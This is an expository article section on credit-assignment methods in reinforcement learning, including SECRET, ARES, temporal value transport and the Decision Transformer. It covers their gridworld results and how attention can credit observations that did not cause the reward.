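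The method can also transport value when nothing early in the episode contributed to later reward. On one task that required memory but no long-term credit assignment, it did slightly worse than the same agent without transport. Transport can strengthen behavior that the agent discovers by luck, but it doesn't help the agent discover that behavior. In the published version, *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the mechanism never activated in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to find a long sequence of actions before it receives any reward.

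### Reward predictors as a source of credit

Another approach trains a separate network to predict rewards, then uses its attention weights to reward the agent for earlier steps. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, 2020) presents SECRET, a method that trains a transformer with one layer and one attention head to predict whether each reward in a recorded episode is positive, negative or zero. When the transformer predicts a non-zero reward correctly, SECRET divides that reward among the earlier steps in proportion to their attention weights.

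SECRET uses these shares to compute a potential φ for each state, and adds

γφ(next state) − φ(state)

to the agent's ordinary reward. With γ = 1, moving into a state with a potential of 0.8 from one with a potential of 0 gives a bonus of 0.8, and moving on to another state with a potential of 0 takes it away again. The bonus can guide early learning, but the agent cannot profit from collecting it repeatedly. For this reason, the added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

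Ferret and colleagues tested the method in Triggers, a gridworld in which the agent has to activate every switch before collecting a prize. A prize gives +1 if all the switches are on and −1 otherwise, so the experimenter knows which earlier actions mattered. After training on 40,000 random episodes, the predictor put most of its attention on these actions. When any attention weight above 0.2 counted as credit, 96% of the credited steps were correct, and the method found 94% of the steps that deserved credit.

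Q-learning agents also learned faster with the added rewards, both in new 8 × 8 mazes and in 12 × 12 mazes, which were larger than any the predictor was trained on. This faster learning is the better evidence that the credit was useful. In a three-dimensional key-and-door task, the predictor attended mainly to steps near key pickups, and its rewards again made learning faster. But Ferret and colleagues had to collect the recordings for this task with a trained agent, because random play rarely earned a reward.

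*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2019) trains a transformer to output a reward for every step, so that the rewards add up to the return of the whole episode. These rewards, rather than the attention weights, serve as credit. Many different sets of rewards can add up to the same return. In Key-to-Door, the network could assign the full reward to the door, since its output there can depend on whether the agent took the key. This would predict every return perfectly, but the reward for taking the key would be as delayed as before.

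If the rewards do not add up correctly, Liu and colleagues can add the remaining error to the learning signal to keep it right on average. They report faster learning on simulated robots that received only a total reward at the end, but they did not test the method in a gridworld.

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) describes ARES, which starts from a transformer that predicts the return of a whole episode. For each step, ARES keeps that step's attention weight in the last row unchanged and sets the rest of the row to zero. The network's output becomes the reward for the state and action at that step. This reward depends on the value vector as well as the attention weight, so it avoids one weakness of ordinary attention maps, which show only the weights.

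The gridworld test of ARES used CliffWalking, a maze with a dangerous edge, and withheld all rewards until the end of the episode. Q-learning agents did better with ARES than with the delayed reward alone, even when the predictor had learned from only 100 random episodes. Across all 13 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, rewards learned from random data helped in seven, made little difference in four and did harm in two, both involving simulated robots.

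Unlike SECRET, ARES does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Holmes and Chi warn that a positive reward in the wrong place can trap an agent in a loop. For example, if entering a corridor cell gives 0.2, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 could step in and out forever for a discounted total of about 10, more than a single reward of 1 at the goal.

### When attention marks something other than a cause

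SECRET and temporal value transport both assume that when a network predicts reward, it attends to moments whose actions helped cause that reward. ARES makes a similar assumption about the moments that contribute to its prediction. Ferret and colleagues reason that a predictor attends to past steps because they reduce its uncertainty about the reward, so those steps explain the reward and deserve credit. But an observation can reduce uncertainty about the reward without having helped cause it.

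In Triggers, a full view of the maze shows which switches are on, so a predictor can attend to the current step and ignore the earlier steps when the agent turned them on. Ferret and colleagues therefore cropped the agent's view to 3 × 3 cells. The same problem would arise in versions of Key-to-Door that show whether the agent holds the key. The predictor could use that information at the door, and the pickup would get no credit even though it caused the reward.

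The opposite error is to credit an action that made no difference. For example, a notice board in a side room might show whether the door will give a reward of 1 in this episode. The door gives the reward in half of the episodes, and the agent can't change this or use the information. An accurate reward predictor would still attend to the board.

If temporal value transport put a weight of 0.9 on the sight of the board, with α = 0.9, going to look at it would earn an artificial reward of 0.81 in the good episodes and nothing in the others, or about 0.4 on average. The agent could then learn a pointless detour. An attention map could look the same in the Active T-Maze, where reading the cue also helps to predict the reward. There, however, the detour is useful because the agent can use the cue to choose its turn.

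Changing the action and measuring the outcome would distinguish them. In the notice-board maze, an agent that skipped the board would earn just as much reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) defines credit by comparing the agent's actions with those of a baseline policy. On a 5 × 5 MiniGrid map with a key and a locked door, picking up the key brought no immediate reward but received about as much credit as opening the door five steps later. When the baseline policy could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door received almost no credit. This credit depends on what the agent would otherwise have done, which attention weights do not measure.

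### Why online agents failed in similar rooms

The Decision Transformer's success is consistent with Ni and colleagues' finding that transformers did not help online agents with long-term credit assignment. They tested agents that relied purely on TD learning, and explicitly excluded methods that use returns as inputs or redistribute rewards. Attention leaves the TD target for the key pickup unchanged, whereas a return-to-go, a transported value or an added reward gives that action a new learning signal. CQL's low score on the same recordings suggests that this signal matters more than the data alone. Memory may also explain part of the gap between CQL and the Decision Transformer, if CQL's value network saw only the current observation.

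Chen and colleagues' agents did not have to explore, and random play succeeded often enough to supply them with examples. Their middle room was also empty, so the return labels depended only on the door reward, whereas Ni and colleagues' middle room contained apples that added to the return. Suppose the apples added a total between 0 and 100, with every total equally likely, and the door added 5. If 3.1% of recorded episodes earned the door reward, only about 4.6% of the top tenth by return would have earned it. Imitating that tenth would teach the agent very little about the key. Conditioning on return-to-go would have a similar problem, because a return of 60 could come from 60 points of apples or from 55 points of apples and the door.

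An online agent can solve an easier version of the task, even with a delayed reward and some distraction. *Look Back* (2026) uses a linear Key-to-Door task in which the agent passes a key, random distractor rewards and a door on the way to a treasure. PPO, an online algorithm, succeeded in 98.1% of episodes, about the same as the paper's own method, which learns from imagined alternatives to the agent's actions.

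A fairer comparison would train a Decision Transformer, a filtered imitator and a transformer that learns Q-values on the same recordings from Ni and colleagues' rooms, first with worthless apples and then with the usual apple rewards. Training an LSTM version of each would show how much attention contributes. If the two hindsight methods beat Q-learning only when the apples were worthless, their advantage would depend on clean return labels. If the transformers also outperformed the LSTMs with the usual apple rewards, that would be evidence that attention itself helps the agent learn the key's value.
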